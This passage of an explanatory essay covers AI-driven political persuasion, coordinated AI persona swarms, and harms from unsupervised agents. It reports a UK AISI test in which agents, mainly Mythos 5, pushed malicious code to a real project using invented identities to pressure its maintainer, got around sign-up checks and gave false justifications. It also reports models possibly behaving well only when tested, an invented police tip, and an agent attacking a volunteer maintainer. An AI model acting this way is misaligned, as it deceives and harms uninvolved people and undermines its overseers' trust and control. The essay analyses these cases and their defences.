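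Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues tried to allow for this in a 2025 paper on the persuasion risks of chatbots. They estimated that persuading one voter with an LLM would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with about $100 using traditional campaign methods. They also thought traditional methods were much easier to expand. On these figures, AI makes political persuasion somewhat cheaper, a much smaller change than the experiments alone might suggest.

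There is little field evidence, and the most striking example comes from an ethically compromised study. For several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. They decided not to publish after an outcry, so other scientists never properly reviewed the result. The forum also attracts people who want to hear counterarguments. Still, its users had plenty of practice at judging arguments, and they did not know they were arguing with a machine.

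The attention limit doesn't protect people from the company that runs a chatbot they already use. More than a billion people use AI, so a company that trained its model to favour one side wouldn't have to recruit an audience. Harm could also occur without such a plan, because a model trained to keep users engaged or satisfied might become more persuasive as a side effect. The useful defence here is for outsiders to test the model, since each user sees only their own conversations and can't tell whether everyone else is being pushed the same way.

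### Coordinated personas

A persuader can also surround people with apparent agreement. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn of this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article published in *Science* in January 2026. They use "swarm" to mean a group of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. Someone who sees 30 apparent neighbours reach the same view independently may reasonably take that as evidence, but if one operator runs all 30 accounts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

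Older bot networks could be detected because they posted identical text at the same time. Russia's Internet Research Agency avoided this in 2016 by employing people, which was expensive and limited what it could do. One later study of its Twitter campaign found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and found no measurable effect on attitudes or voting. AI swarms don't need wages, but it isn't clear that they would find it easier to reach people beyond a small, already partisan audience.

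The campaigns investigators documented by 2025 had some of the features on Schroeder and colleagues' list. In 2024, researchers at Clemson University identified 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times with the help of LLMs, mostly in replies about American politics. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. The operation used it to write posts and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral.

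These cases show that the coordination is feasible, but the evidence that it changes many minds is weak. They include only campaigns that were caught, so the most careful ones may be missing. Schroeder and colleagues propose looking for statistical signs of coordination across accounts, rather than suspicious wording in single posts, and testing detectors against simulated swarms. Only platforms have enough data to do this well. Mail providers had the same advantage over spammers, and they had a reason to use it because spam annoyed their customers. A social media company may be less eager to find out that many of its active users are fake.

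### When nobody reads the step

When an agent acts without a person reading each step, the user has no chance to doubt its errors. The share of errors believed or acted on in the formula for harm therefore rises towards 100%, unless something other than the user stops them.

Mistakes also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 26% of 30-step tasks. Some mistakes are easy to repair, and an agent can catch some of its own, but a user who reads only the final summary may see no sign that a step went wrong. Users could check each step if they were asked to approve it, but someone who has approved 200 harmless steps is likely to approve the next one without reading it, for the same reason that people stop checking a tool that has seemed reliable.

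The harm can also fall on people who never chose to use the tool. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) mentions an earlier case in which a Claude model under test sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Experience with chatbots would not have helped the detectives, because they were reading a tip form rather than using a chatbot.

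A milder case occurred on Wikipedia in early March 2026, when a suspected AI agent named TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others, as Adair reports. Editors blocked it without having to show that its articles were wrong, because Wikipedia has long required anyone who runs a bot to get approval first and use a clearly labelled account. ClueBot NG works under the same policy. The rule lets editors contact the person responsible for a bot and quickly block any bot that hasn't been approved.

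Blocking a bot depends on recognising it. An agent that edits at a human pace under an ordinary username could escape notice for much longer. The block also stopped only the account, so the bot's owner could run the same software again under another name.

### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people. The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as was normal in its tests.

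In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs (21%) with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 79 runs with other models. The runs weren't all independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It invented identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. An outside developer ran some of the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious, and the maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It noticed the activity through general security monitoring, up to three days after the behaviour began, and then shut everything down within an hour.

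AISI puts only part of the blame on the model. Some runs contained faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, and nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day in October as AISI's follow-up. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and, according to Bot Mutiny, said it had never seen this kind of social engineering against real people in an earlier incident or internal test.

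To find out what would have stopped the attack, Anthropic restarted the recorded run from different points, without real internet access.

| Where the run restarted | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early | None | Attack began in 83% of replays |
| Early | Model's reasoning noted possible harm to real people | Attack began in 13% |
| Middle or late | None | Model stopped by itself in 2% |
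| Middle or late | Record showed that the developers were real | Model stopped in 5% |

AISI's result seems to contradict the second row, but AISI and Anthropic made different kinds of edits. AISI repeatedly edited a summary of the situation to make clear that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, and this "did not reduce Mythos 5's attack rate" (quoted in Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack*, 2026). AISI supplied a fact and left the model to draw the conclusion, whereas Anthropic inserted the conclusion into the model's reasoning before the attack started. The model may need to consider the harm early, and having the relevant information doesn't ensure that it will.

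*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from AISI, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree. A false justification may reassure a supervisor who reads a model's reasoning. AISI cautions that the reasoning may not have caused the behaviour.

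Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. AISI notes that these models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved well only for the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) focuses on this disagreement. If AISI's worry is right, such tests will become less informative as models get better at recognising them.

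One incident in an unusual set-up can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. This supports the optimists' view, because it means that an institutional filter already existed and somebody had turned it off, but it also means that safety depended on whether the filter was on. AISI (2026) thinks the lessons matter beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

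### Which old defences carry over

Websites and mail providers have already coped with automated attacks, such as vandals' scripts on Wikipedia and spam sent by botnets with no human reading each message. Some of the same defences will probably work on AI agents, but several rely on an attacker who keeps the same name, address, wording or pace.

| Defence | What it assumes about the attacker | How it fares against AI agents |
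|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account or address | Stays recognisable | Weak if a new identity is cheap |
| Matching repeated text | Reuses its wording | Weak, as each message can differ |
| Identity checks at sign-up | Can't cheaply pass as many people | Useful if the checks are strict |
| Rate limits | Needs many actions from each account | Good against floods, weak against swarms or one harmful act |
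| Liability | Has an operator whom a court can find | Good for companies, weak for anonymous operators |
| Limited permissions and review before acceptance | Very little | Good while reviewers have time |

AISI's incident tested the first and third rows. The model got around some of the software site's sign-up checks, and when people challenged its code, it considered switching to a new identity. Stricter checks would make this harder, but they would also burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including many Wikipedia editors, which counts as residual harm.

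Rate limits stop a single agent from flooding a site, but they don't stop many accounts acting together. If a site allows each account 20 posts a day, 500 accounts can publish 5,000 posts a day while each stays at half the limit. The attack on the software project needed only one accepted change, so no reasonable limit on volume would have prevented it.

Liability depends on identifying the person or company responsible for an AI system, not on recognising the system itself. A court can hold a company responsible for what its agent did, just as Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot. Dividing the blame is harder. In AISI's test, one organisation had built the model, another had removed the filters and written the faulty instructions, and the model used a method that neither organisation wanted. AISI identified itself, told the affected people and worked with the website to clean up. Someone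 who runs an agent anonymously from a home computer would have strong reasons not to come forward.

Permissions and review carry over best to AI systems because they don't require anyone to identify the attacker. An agent that can read a calendar but can't send messages can't send a false tip to the police, whatever its reasoning. AISI has likewise committed to running these cyber evaluations without internet access until it has stronger controls. A reviewer can reject bad code without knowing whether a person, a script or an AI agent wrote it.

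That stopped Mythos 5, but AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow, because it rested on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Many of the people keeping watch are volunteers, and agents can add to their work and make it unpleasant. In a post about its research in summer 2026, Anthropic describes how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.
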